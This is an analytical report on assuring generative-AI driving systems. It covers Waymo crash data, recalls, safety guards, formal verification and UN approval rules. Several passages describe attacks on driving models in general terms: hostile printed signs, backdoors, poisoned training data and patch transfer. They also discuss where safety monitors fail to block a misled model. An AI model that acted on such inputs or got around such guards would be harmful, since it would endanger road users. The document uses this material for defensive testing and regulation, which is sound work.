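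Waymo combines all its driverless miles in its safety statistics, whichever version of the software drove them. It says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Pooling the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it could hide a bad update. If ten versions drive equal distances and the last has four times the crash rate of the other nine, the combined rate rises by only 30%. Waymo says it uses a separate approval process, not these statistics, to decide whether a new version is ready.

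### Why mileage says almost nothing about attacks

Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their formulas treat failures as chance events. A fleet's failure rate weights each condition by how common it is, so a sign designed to attack the model doesn't affect the rate until someone puts one up, even if the model would obey it every time.

An attacker can change overnight how often cars encounter inputs that make them fail. If a sign makes a model choose the wrong action in 80% of encounters, and 500 robotaxis pass it every day, it will cause 400 wrong decisions a day. The cars run the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would probably react to the sign differently. Doubling the mileage before the attack would halve the upper bound on the rate of accidental failures, but the developer would learn nothing new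 about the sign. To learn about attacks, the tester has to count attempts by a capable attacker instead of miles.

Mileage does provide some evidence about text that isn't meant to influence a car. A fleet passes many billboards and shop signs in 300 million miles, so a low crash rate suggests that ordinary wording rarely causes a serious crash. Crash statistics leave out route changes and unnecessary stops, so they can't show whether the wording causes either.

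### What the crash comparisons show

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These reports include minor scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

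IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes were classified as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower.

At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 200 crashes. If that number is exact, chance variation in the 64 crashes gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. The researchers' judgement adds uncertainty, but they would have had to miss many crashes to reverse the result. If they had missed 32, the reduction would still be 52%.

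The results varied by city, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small, with 35% fewer in San Francisco. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues think classifying crash descriptions by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

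Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares its crash counts with the number expected at the human rate, calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The second row has only three crashes, so the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, again treating the human rate as exact. The reduction in injury crashes is close to IIHS's 81%, but the two results are not independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and crash reports and Waymo's longer period includes the years IIHS studied.

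Some of the human drivers in the comparison are drunk, tired or in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also leaves out freeways because it says it has driven too few miles on them.

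Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanged software. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets, but they do not measure how much its generative models contributed. An opinion article in Streetsblog points out that crash statistics also miss failures in which nobody is hit, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. Several such failures have come to light since Waymo released its software. No public account appears to trace any of them to a generative component, but few published descriptions are detailed enough to rule one out.

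### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is withdrawn. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to do this. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, would set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

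Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating every event and had already made many changes. SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* cites a count of at least 24 incidents in Austin within a year.

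In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the update complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives a lower count of 19 violations in Austin and adds six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations may undercount violations, because someone has to witness and report a violation before the police can issue a citation.

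A closed-loop simulation or a track test with a real bus could have found this defect before release. Many of these cars would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped, so the tester also has to keep the bus in place for different lengths of time, let other traffic move, and fail the car if it sets off too early.

The zero-failure bound also applies to encounters. A car that handles 3,000 independent bus stops correctly has a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Simulation can produce that many stops far sooner than road driving can, and the tester can repeat the whole set after each update. The stops have to vary in the same ways as real ones, so repeating one easy stop 3,000 times would not count.

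### The power cut and the Fourth of July

In December 2025, a power cut across San Francisco stranded Waymo robotaxis. On 4 July 2026, a fireworks display drew more than 100,000 people to the city's waterfront, and Waymo cars got stuck in the gridlock. According to the news site News Anyway, they blocked traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people trying to leave. The cars had trouble with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began.

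Ordinary mileage statistics are poorly suited to incidents like these two, which involved many cars at once. The zero-failure bound assumes failures are independent, but a power cut affects every car in the area at the same time. A fleet might experience only one citywide power cut in 300 million miles, so its record would contain a single trial of that event.

Testing one car at one junction with dark traffic lights might not have revealed the problem either. Waymo's cars can ask a remote employee for help in unusual situations. A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars that each need one minute of help every 100 minutes would keep an average of eight employees busy. If a power cut made each car ask every five minutes, the company would need 160. News Anyway does not say whether a shortage of remote help contributed to the December failure, but only a test of the whole fleet could reveal such a shortage.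 In that test, the developer would simulate hundreds of cars, the remote staff, the data network and the depots, and switch off all the traffic lights.

The Fourth of July was easier to prepare for because the date was known in advance. A simulation with closed streets, dense crowds and hundreds of robotaxis could have shown how many cars the waterfront could hold before they blocked each other. If the simulated cars got stuck, Waymo could have kept its real ones away that evening. Testing crowds and road closures together is also a basic part of scenario coverage.

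The available accounts describe stranded cars but don't identify the software decisions that led to them. A generative planner that fails to choose a path through a crowd could cause such a blockage, but so could a conventional planner or a cautious rule about when to wait for help.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", the engineers' term for a system that falls short even though none of its parts has broken. It rejected the description of emergency scenes as rare "edge cases" and said it would meet developers by the end of the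 month to hear their solutions. The accompanying press release, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, also mentions work on federal performance standards.

The letter does not name a company or a software component. It also gives no number of incidents or miles, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* concludes that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest US robotaxi fleet.

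Several earlier tests could have found these failures, provided they scored the right behaviour. A model does well on a typical corruption benchmark if it keeps the same path when smoke obscures the road. Near a fire, though, the smoke is also a warning, and the model should change its path. Testers therefore need separate scenes in which smoke, flares or cones require a different decision.

Flashing lights also require video. Alpamayo's default input spans only 0.4 seconds, so a light that is off for half a second at a time could be dark in every frame. Tests should also cover the car's response, because it may identify an ambulance and still stop in its way. Closed-loop simulation can test that response, and a track test with real cones, flares and an emergency vehicle can confirm it at low speed.

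A generative component might matter more here than in the other failures, because Waymo uses its VLM to interpret scenes such as a burning vehicle. If a Waymo car drove towards a fire, the VLM may have missed it, signalled too late, or sent a correct signal that the rest of the software overrode. Each fault would need a different repair, and only someone with the car's internal records could tell which one occurred.

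### Closed lanes, floods and hidden police officers

In three recalls in 2026, Waymo first responded by restricting where or when its cars drive. One recall concerned cars that slowed down and then drove into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA's notice lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. A second notice, from NHTSA (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo again changed the scope of its operations while it worked on a repair.

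Such restrictions shrink the operational design domain (ODD) until the software is ready. They work best for conditions an operator can identify in advance, such as heavy rain, and less well for lane closures that can appear overnight. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody had reported a collision or injury from these events. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have excluded any such collision or injury because it covers only surface streets.

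ISO's list of attributes for describing an ODD already includes temporary structures, so a test plan based on it should include closed lanes. The tester could vary the cone spacing, lighting and car speed in simulation, then repeat the worst cases on a track.

Waymo filed a separate recall after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. A test with single images would miss this failure because each image might be easy to interpret on its own. In closed-loop simulation, the tester can drive a truck between the car and the officer for two seconds and check whether the car still follows the officer's directions. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November. Neither recall report in The Straits Times mentions a generative model.

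### San Francisco's proposed tests

Some weeks after NHTSA's letter, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary to require evidence from robotaxi companies before they deploy at scale. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote. News Anyway lists four requirements. Companies would have to:

- clear disabled vehicles quickly from traffic lanes
- reroute their cars during emergencies
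- share live operating data with local agencies
- show through testing that their systems can cope with surges in traffic and demand.

Lurie has little legal authority over the technology himself, so he is also backing a federal bill on how autonomous vehicles perform in emergencies.

Waymo told Business Insider that it appreciated the mayor's input and promised to continue working with city agencies. It said its robotaxis had supported some of the city's biggest events, including football World Cup matches. Waymo did not say in the quoted reply whether it would accept the tests, and News Anyway quotes no other operator. Success at earlier events is relevant evidence, but it does not show how many cars the system can handle when streets close unexpectedly or the power fails.

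The proposal addresses the fleet-level failures that mileage and single-car tests are likely to miss. To enforce it, the state would need numbers, such as how many disabled cars a company must clear at once and within how many minutes. Sharing live data would help the city manage an incident but would not test the cars.

An article in Streetsblog usefully proposes that manufacturers also identify situations in which normal driving rules conflict with emergency directions, demonstrate what the car does in each, and state what a remote helper may authorise. This would cover cases such as an officer giving directions at a junction or an ambulance behind a stopped robotaxi.

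Neither proposal covers deliberate disruption. A false closure sign could send robotaxis into the same side street until they blocked it, without any collision. A surge test could place such a sign in the simulated city and measure how many cars follow it before the operator notices.

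## Design arguments and independent safety monitors

Neither simulation nor road mileage can show before release that a generative model will almost never fail, so a developer may limit the harm its failures cause. A simpler component, called a monitor or guard, checks each trajectory the model proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer then needs strong evidence that the guard works, and engineers can inspect its code line by line, but the developer can accept weaker evidence about the model.

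### A monitor that checks the stopping distance

Suppose a monitor blocks any trajectory that would bring the car too close to a stationary vehicle to stop behind it. The car needs a gap of at least

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*b* + *m*

where *v* is its speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, *b* the deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, *d* = 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 metres.

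If a truck is standing 40 metres ahead and the model proposes keeping the current speed, the monitor calculates the gap at each waypoint. The gap would be 29.5 metres after 0.7 seconds, which is enough, but only 28 metres after 0.8 seconds, so the monitor rejects the trajectory. It can request another while there is time, but must brake if none passes before the gap shrinks to 28.25 metres.

A vehicle that is moving ahead at speed *u* also needs some distance to stop, so the required gap is smaller:

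*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c* + *m*, or *m* if that is larger

Here *c* is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second and *c* is 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 14.2 metres. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules, uses a similar formula that also allows for the car speeding up during the delay.

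The monitor checks the model's trajectory against the same rule whether fog, a misspelled command, a hostile sign or a backdoor led to it. Even an attacker with full control of the model's output could not make the car break that rule, as long as the monitor receives correct measurements and can apply the brakes.

If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 47 metres. A monitor that assumed a dry road would trigger braking 28.25 metres from the truck, and the car would hit it at about 36 km/h. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would reject many normal trajectories in dry city traffic. The rule also covers only one hazard, so it does not protect against a car approaching from the side or a false sign that sends the vehicle down an empty street.

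### The argument for guarding the model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the general argument for this design. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Airliners should have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

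Aircraft makers need far less testing because they also understand and check the design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can use *n* hours without failure to predict another 10*n* hours without failure. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to start with that confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting it as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems.

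An independent guard is simplest when it doesn't need to interpret its surroundings. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and take over at the boundary. A simple guard could also be enough for a shuttle bus on its own closed track. On a public street, the guard needs the positions of other road users, and Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to provide them.

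| Design | Can engineers give strong assurance for it? |
|---|---|
| AI perception and planning without a guard | No |
| Guard that relies on the same AI perception | No, since a pedestrian missed by one is missed by both |
| Guard with its own, different AI perception | No, although it may improve safety |
| Guard that uses the combined results of different AI perception systems | Only weakly |
| Conventional backup with simple sensing of its own | Yes, if it covers the hazards, but it may brake abruptly or too often |
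| AI-based safety guard plus a conventional backup | Yes, on the same condition, with fewer interventions by the backup |

The design in the last row uses defence in depth, and Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to a nuclear power plant. The plant's normal controls keep it running efficiently, a limitation system corrects it when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails. The limitation system cannot guarantee safety, but it is useful because it can prevent expensive shutdowns.

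In a car, the main model might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A conventional backup would detect an unknown obstacle at close range and brake hard. A safety guard between the two could treat the object as an obstacle earlier and change lanes, so the backup would not have to act.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into **micro-ODDs**, narrow sets of conditions that each have a suitable backup. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway might need a longer-range camera and a guard that reduces speed. A detector identifies the current conditions and selects the backup. Engineers then need evidence for several narrow claims instead of one claim about all driving, but they must also show that the detector selects the right backup.

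### The guard needs perception too

The main objection is that a formula for stopping distance is useless if the guard fails to detect a truck. The guard may have to interpret the same difficult scene as the model, and both may misinterpret it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and say that no one can yet provide strong assurance for perception based on machine learning.

Using different types of sensors offers partial protection, since a written instruction that misleads a vision-language-action model (VLA) would not hide an obstacle from radar or lidar. But software still has to interpret the sensor data. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, reports that the robotaxi's sensors had detected the bus, but its software effectively filtered out the rear section.

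Developers can also use a different algorithm, perhaps with the same sensors. The main model has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, whereas a guard can draw a generous box around any object and keep the car out of it. The benefit depends on how often both fail together:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(guard fails, given that the model fails)

If a model and its guard each fail in one of 10,000 situations and their failures are independent, both fail in one of 100 million. If the guard instead fails in 1% of the situations where the model fails, both fail in one of a million, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to prove that the failures are independent, because some situations are hard for any system.

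A tester should measure the guard on scenes where the model fails, because the guard could appear to perform much better on random scenes. The tester should also run attack searches against the model and the guard together.

The guard can also check a narrower claim, such as "no solid object is within stopping distance in this lane". A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why that might help. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that did not need to classify her would have avoided part of this problem, but it would still have had to detect that she was moving into the car's path.

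Simple last-second guards are easier to assure partly because they cover fewer dangers. Some engineers argue that such a guard can be simple because it has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US crash study with 37 categories of accident, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions.

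### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification might help when a guard needs a neural network for perception, or when a developer wants to do without a guard. It aims to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set. A proof rules out any input in that set that violates the property, which an attack search that finds nothing cannot do.

Many verifiers track the range of values each part of a network can take. If a neuron computes *y* = 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, then *y* must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but the ranges become too wide as they pass through the network. If a later neuron subtracts *y* from itself, the result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two copies separately calculates a range from −0.6 to 0.6. The verifier can narrow the range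 by splitting the problem into cases, but forty neurons with two possible states each can produce about a trillion cases.

Researchers compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Speed and the ability to handle larger networks were still the main points of comparison in the next round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

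The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for proving that a network has no backdoor at roughly 10 million parameters. Above that size, verification tools run out of time or produce ranges too wide to be useful. The survey calls vision-language transformers, the type of network behind most VLMs, effectively unverifiable.

A newer paper, *Veriphi* (2026), examines a different property in a larger network, which has 105.8 million parameters and plans the loading of Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. For four of ten sampled problems, the verification tool proved that the network tolerated input changes of up to 5%, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17% to 69%. Each proof also covers only small changes around one problem, not every loading plan.

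The first version of Alpamayo has about 95 times as many parameters, and the newest more than 300 times as many. The loading network takes 23,840 input values, while sixteen colour images of 448 by 280 pixels contain about 6 million. Text adds still more possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ commands of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every one. A carmaker could avoid this by limiting the model to a short list of commands, but it cannot limit what the cameras record in the same way.

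Larger computers would not solve the problem of deciding what to prove. A verifier can check that a small change in pixel values leaves the path almost unchanged, but the path may have been wrong to begin with, and the check does not cover larger changes, such as the addition of a sign with a written instruction. To prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, someone would have to define mathematically which possible images contain one. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that the real aim is accurate perception, and that robustness is only part of it.

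A proof may also fail to cover the program that runs in the car. The survey on backdoors warns that a malicious compiler could add a backdoor when it turns the verified network into executable code. Tools that check the code itself can handle single layers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that they solved only a single-digit percentage of the tests with whole networks. Formal verification is therefore more useful for the guard's short rules than for a driving VLA.

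### What developers put beside their models

NVIDIA offers a layer of fixed rules that runs alongside Alpamayo and includes automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The layer also includes what the company calls "world model perception", so the rules may still depend on a learned interpretation of the scene.

NVIDIA's Ali Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes a similar design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI system drives the car, and a separate conventional system runs in parallel, with redundancy in sensing, planning and control. The CLA earned the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme. The score is good evidence about crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, but it does not show how reliably the conventional system would block a dangerous trajectory from Alpamayo.

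The CLA also relies on its driver. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), the head of Mercedes-Benz calls the version he tried a very sophisticated "level two" system, which a human must supervise.

Waymo calls its validation layer, which checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, a "hard backstop", but also says the layer is AI-based and uses methods that include reinforcement learning. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, such a guard can reduce risk but cannot provide strong assurance without a conventional backup. The layer's independence is also unclear because, according to Waymo, the part of its foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. An error in that part could therefore affect both the trajectories and their validation.

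Waymo's failures with school buses show that a check against traffic laws is not enough by itself. Waymo has not said whether the check lacked the right rule, received a wrong description of the scene or was not yet in use.

The companies' accounts include no figures for how many dangerous trajectories their safety layers miss or how many safe ones they block. A tester with access to the software could measure both by feeding the layer trajectories known to be safe or dangerous, first with correct information about the scene and then with the car's own perception. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much of the protection depends on perception.

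### Cummings's case for a ban

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, opposes using generative models even with such safeguards. In the slides for her 2025 keynote, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she recommends that generative AI should "never" be part of a safety-critical system. The slides don't include her reasons, but she gives them in her paper on weapons, where she extends the argument to any system that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone.

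Cummings's main reason is that generative models hallucinate, and researchers cannot predict when. She cites hallucination rates of 29% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. These rates are evidence of a serious problem in older chatbots, but they do not measure how often a driving model produces a dangerous path.

Cummings also objects that the same input can produce different outputs. In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she argues that people in transport, medicine and defence underestimate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. Developers can remove much of the variation by fixing a model's random seed. That would make tests easier to repeat but not make the answers correct, and a slightly different camera image could still change the path.

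Cummings supports her case with the record of self-driving cars. In US crash reports, missed objects account for about 10% of crashes and false detections for about twice as many. In a false-detection crash, the car typically brakes for something that isn't there and the vehicle behind hits it. This evidence is indirect because, as Cummings writes, self-driving cars did not yet contain generative AI. Waymo's trajectory model is now generative, and the low injury rate of Waymo's fleet is evidence against a blanket ban, although that rate reflects the whole system and not just the model.

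In her view, human supervision does not solve the problem either, because remote operators who receive many false reports under time pressure can become overloaded or start to accept whatever the system recommends.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the strongest answer, which is that safety depends on the whole system. If a guard reliably blocks dangerous trajectories, a hallucination leads to a rejected proposal instead of a crash. Cummings replies that even inside a larger system, a generative component is too likely to contribute to a harmful outcome. She is right wherever the guard cannot recognise the error. For example, a rule about stopping distance would prevent a car from accelerating into a truck, but would allow it to brake hard for a truck that does not exist.

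Despite the word "never", the two sides partly agree. Neither thinks a generative model can currently be assured on its own, and Cummings calls automatic braking a "must-have". She also proposes a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, lasting until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges for rare situations. She concedes that such systems cannot mature in simulation alone, since phantom braking only became apparent once cars were on the road.

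A developer could reduce the risk by letting a vision-language model (VLM) request only cautious actions, such as slowing down or taking another route. Cummings's rule would exclude even this, because she does not want generative AI to influence a safety-critical system at all. The crashes caused by phantom braking support her position, since an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can injure people. To justify an exception, the developer would have to show how often the VLM requests unnecessary stops and limit how hard the car may brake when no other sensor confirms the hazard.

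## Security audits and safety cases for approving road vehicles

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs a public authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The authority usually works with a technical service, a testing organisation it has appointed. For a car driven by a generative model, they review the manufacturer's security processes, its argument that the car is safe and its plan for monitoring the car after release. They see only part of the manufacturer's testing, so the result depends heavily on what they know to ask for.

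### What a cybersecurity audit examines

UN Regulation No. 155 has covered vehicle cybersecurity since 2021, and approval under it takes two steps. The authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the processes the company uses to find and rate threats, test its defences, control its suppliers and respond to attacks on cars already sold. The authority then checks that the company applied these processes to the vehicle type, and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle.

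Many manufacturers base this work on ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. Its threat analysis has five main steps:

1. List what an attacker could compromise, such as the braking function.
2. Describe the damage that could follow and the paths by which an attacker could cause it.
3. Rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Rate the feasibility of the attack, for instance by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires.
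5. Combine the ratings into a risk value, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

A printed sign that makes a car drive towards a pedestrian could cause severe harm, so the risk value depends on the attack's feasibility rating. If the car uses a public model such as Alpamayo, feasibility is high because an attacker can search for effective wording at home and then needs only a printer. If the carmaker uses a private model that outsiders cannot query, rating the attack as barely feasible is justified only if attacks built on public models fail on it. In the transfer study by Fernandez and colleagues, patches made for one research model succeeded on others in more than half of the frames. The analyst therefore needs a transfer test on the carmaker's model before choosing a rating.

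A conventional penetration test would probably miss this attack. The testers try to break into the car through its mobile connection, Bluetooth or diagnostic port, and succeed if they reach a protected function. A hostile sign reaches the model through a camera that is working as intended, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. The authority should therefore ask for an adversarial test of the model in addition to the penetration test.

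The list of threats in the original annex to Regulation 155 covers the manufacturer's servers and the car's communication channels, update process, and stored data and code. It does not mention adversarial images or poisoned training data. The closest entries concern false messages sent to the vehicle and compromised parts from suppliers. But the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority that knows about these attacks can demand an analysis of them. ISO/SAE 21434 similarly prescribes a process that can cover an attack on a model if the analyst thinks to include it.

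Supplier control matters most for backdoors. A manufacturer has to show how it manages security risks from its suppliers. For an ordinary component, it may do this through a contract, a security review and a duty to report vulnerabilities. For a purchased vision-language model (VLM), the contract would also need to give the manufacturer access to the training records.

### Updates and retrained models

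UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates requires the manufacturer to record which software each vehicle type has, protect updates from tampering and determine whether an update affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The protection against tampering applies only while the update is being delivered, so it does not cover tampering with a model during training.

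It is also hard to tell which functions a retrained model affects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, UN experts in 2023 considered guidance that AI-related updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. If regulators applied this guidance strictly to a company that releases a retrained model every six weeks, they would have to examine almost nine versions a year.

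In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which manufacturers would have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal avoids both AI test procedures for individual products and re-approval of model updates. This would keep approval manageable, but an audit of the management system would show only that the company has a procedure for testing new versions, not that a particular version resists attack. To close part of this gap, an authority could keep a set of undisclosed scenes and attack searches and have the technical service run them on each major update.

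### Where a hostile sign falls between the safety standards

Cybersecurity rules cover attacks, while separate standards cover accidental failures. The table lists several events and the standard that mainly applies to each.

| Event | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A camera breaks | ISO 26262, on faults in hardware and software |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera | ISO 21448, on hazards when nothing is broken |
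| The training images contain too few wheelchairs | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles |
| Someone sends false commands over the car's network | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |
| A printed sign misleads the model | No single standard |

ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", that is, with hazards a system can cause even when every part works as designed. Engineers using it reduce the risk in the hazardous scenarios they know and search for ones they do not know yet. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue that AI and open environments make this kind of safety assurance especially uncertain.

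ISO 21448 leaves successful attacks to the cybersecurity standard. A safety team might therefore leave a sign written to mislead the car's model to the security team, which might set it aside because nobody has broken into the car. But a model that follows any text it sees has a weakness regardless of who wrote the text. The security team can search for the most effective sign, and the safety team can measure how the car responds to it.

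ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the development of AI components in more detail, including their safety requirements, datasets, tests and monitoring, and the argument that they are safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before it has a full standard. Like the other standards in the table, it does not set a maximum attack success rate (ASR) for a driving model.

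*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for self-driving vehicles. It adds UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that cover the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, and ISO 5083, which covers the design and testing of automated driving systems (ADSs). A safety case can connect evidence from the safety and security teams, but only if it includes a claim about the relevant attack.

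### The rules adopted on 24 June 2026

WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADSs) on 24 June 2026. The two sets have nearly the same technical content but different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Participants include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
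| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template for national rules |
| Reviewer of the safety case | Approval authority | Approval authority or designated assessor, depending on the country |

Twelve parties voted for the Global Technical Regulation, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It took effect as a template the same day. Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. It will not enter into force if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework would enter into force in roughly one month, which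 is wrong for Regulation 185.

Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The ADS must perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), but may ask a driver to take over when it leaves that domain. Supervised systems such as XPENG's VLA 2.0 fall under other rules, including UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance.

A manufacturer has to provide five things, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out:

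- a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which the authority can audit
- evidence that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence
- monitoring of vehicles in service, with reports of critical and significant occurrences
- a data recorder for the automated driving system.

The main requirement is that the ADS be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The rules do not prescribe one way to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft advice that lets manufacturers choose or combine several approaches, with none considered better in advance. For example, a company might compare crash rates or simulate how quickly an attentive driver would brake.

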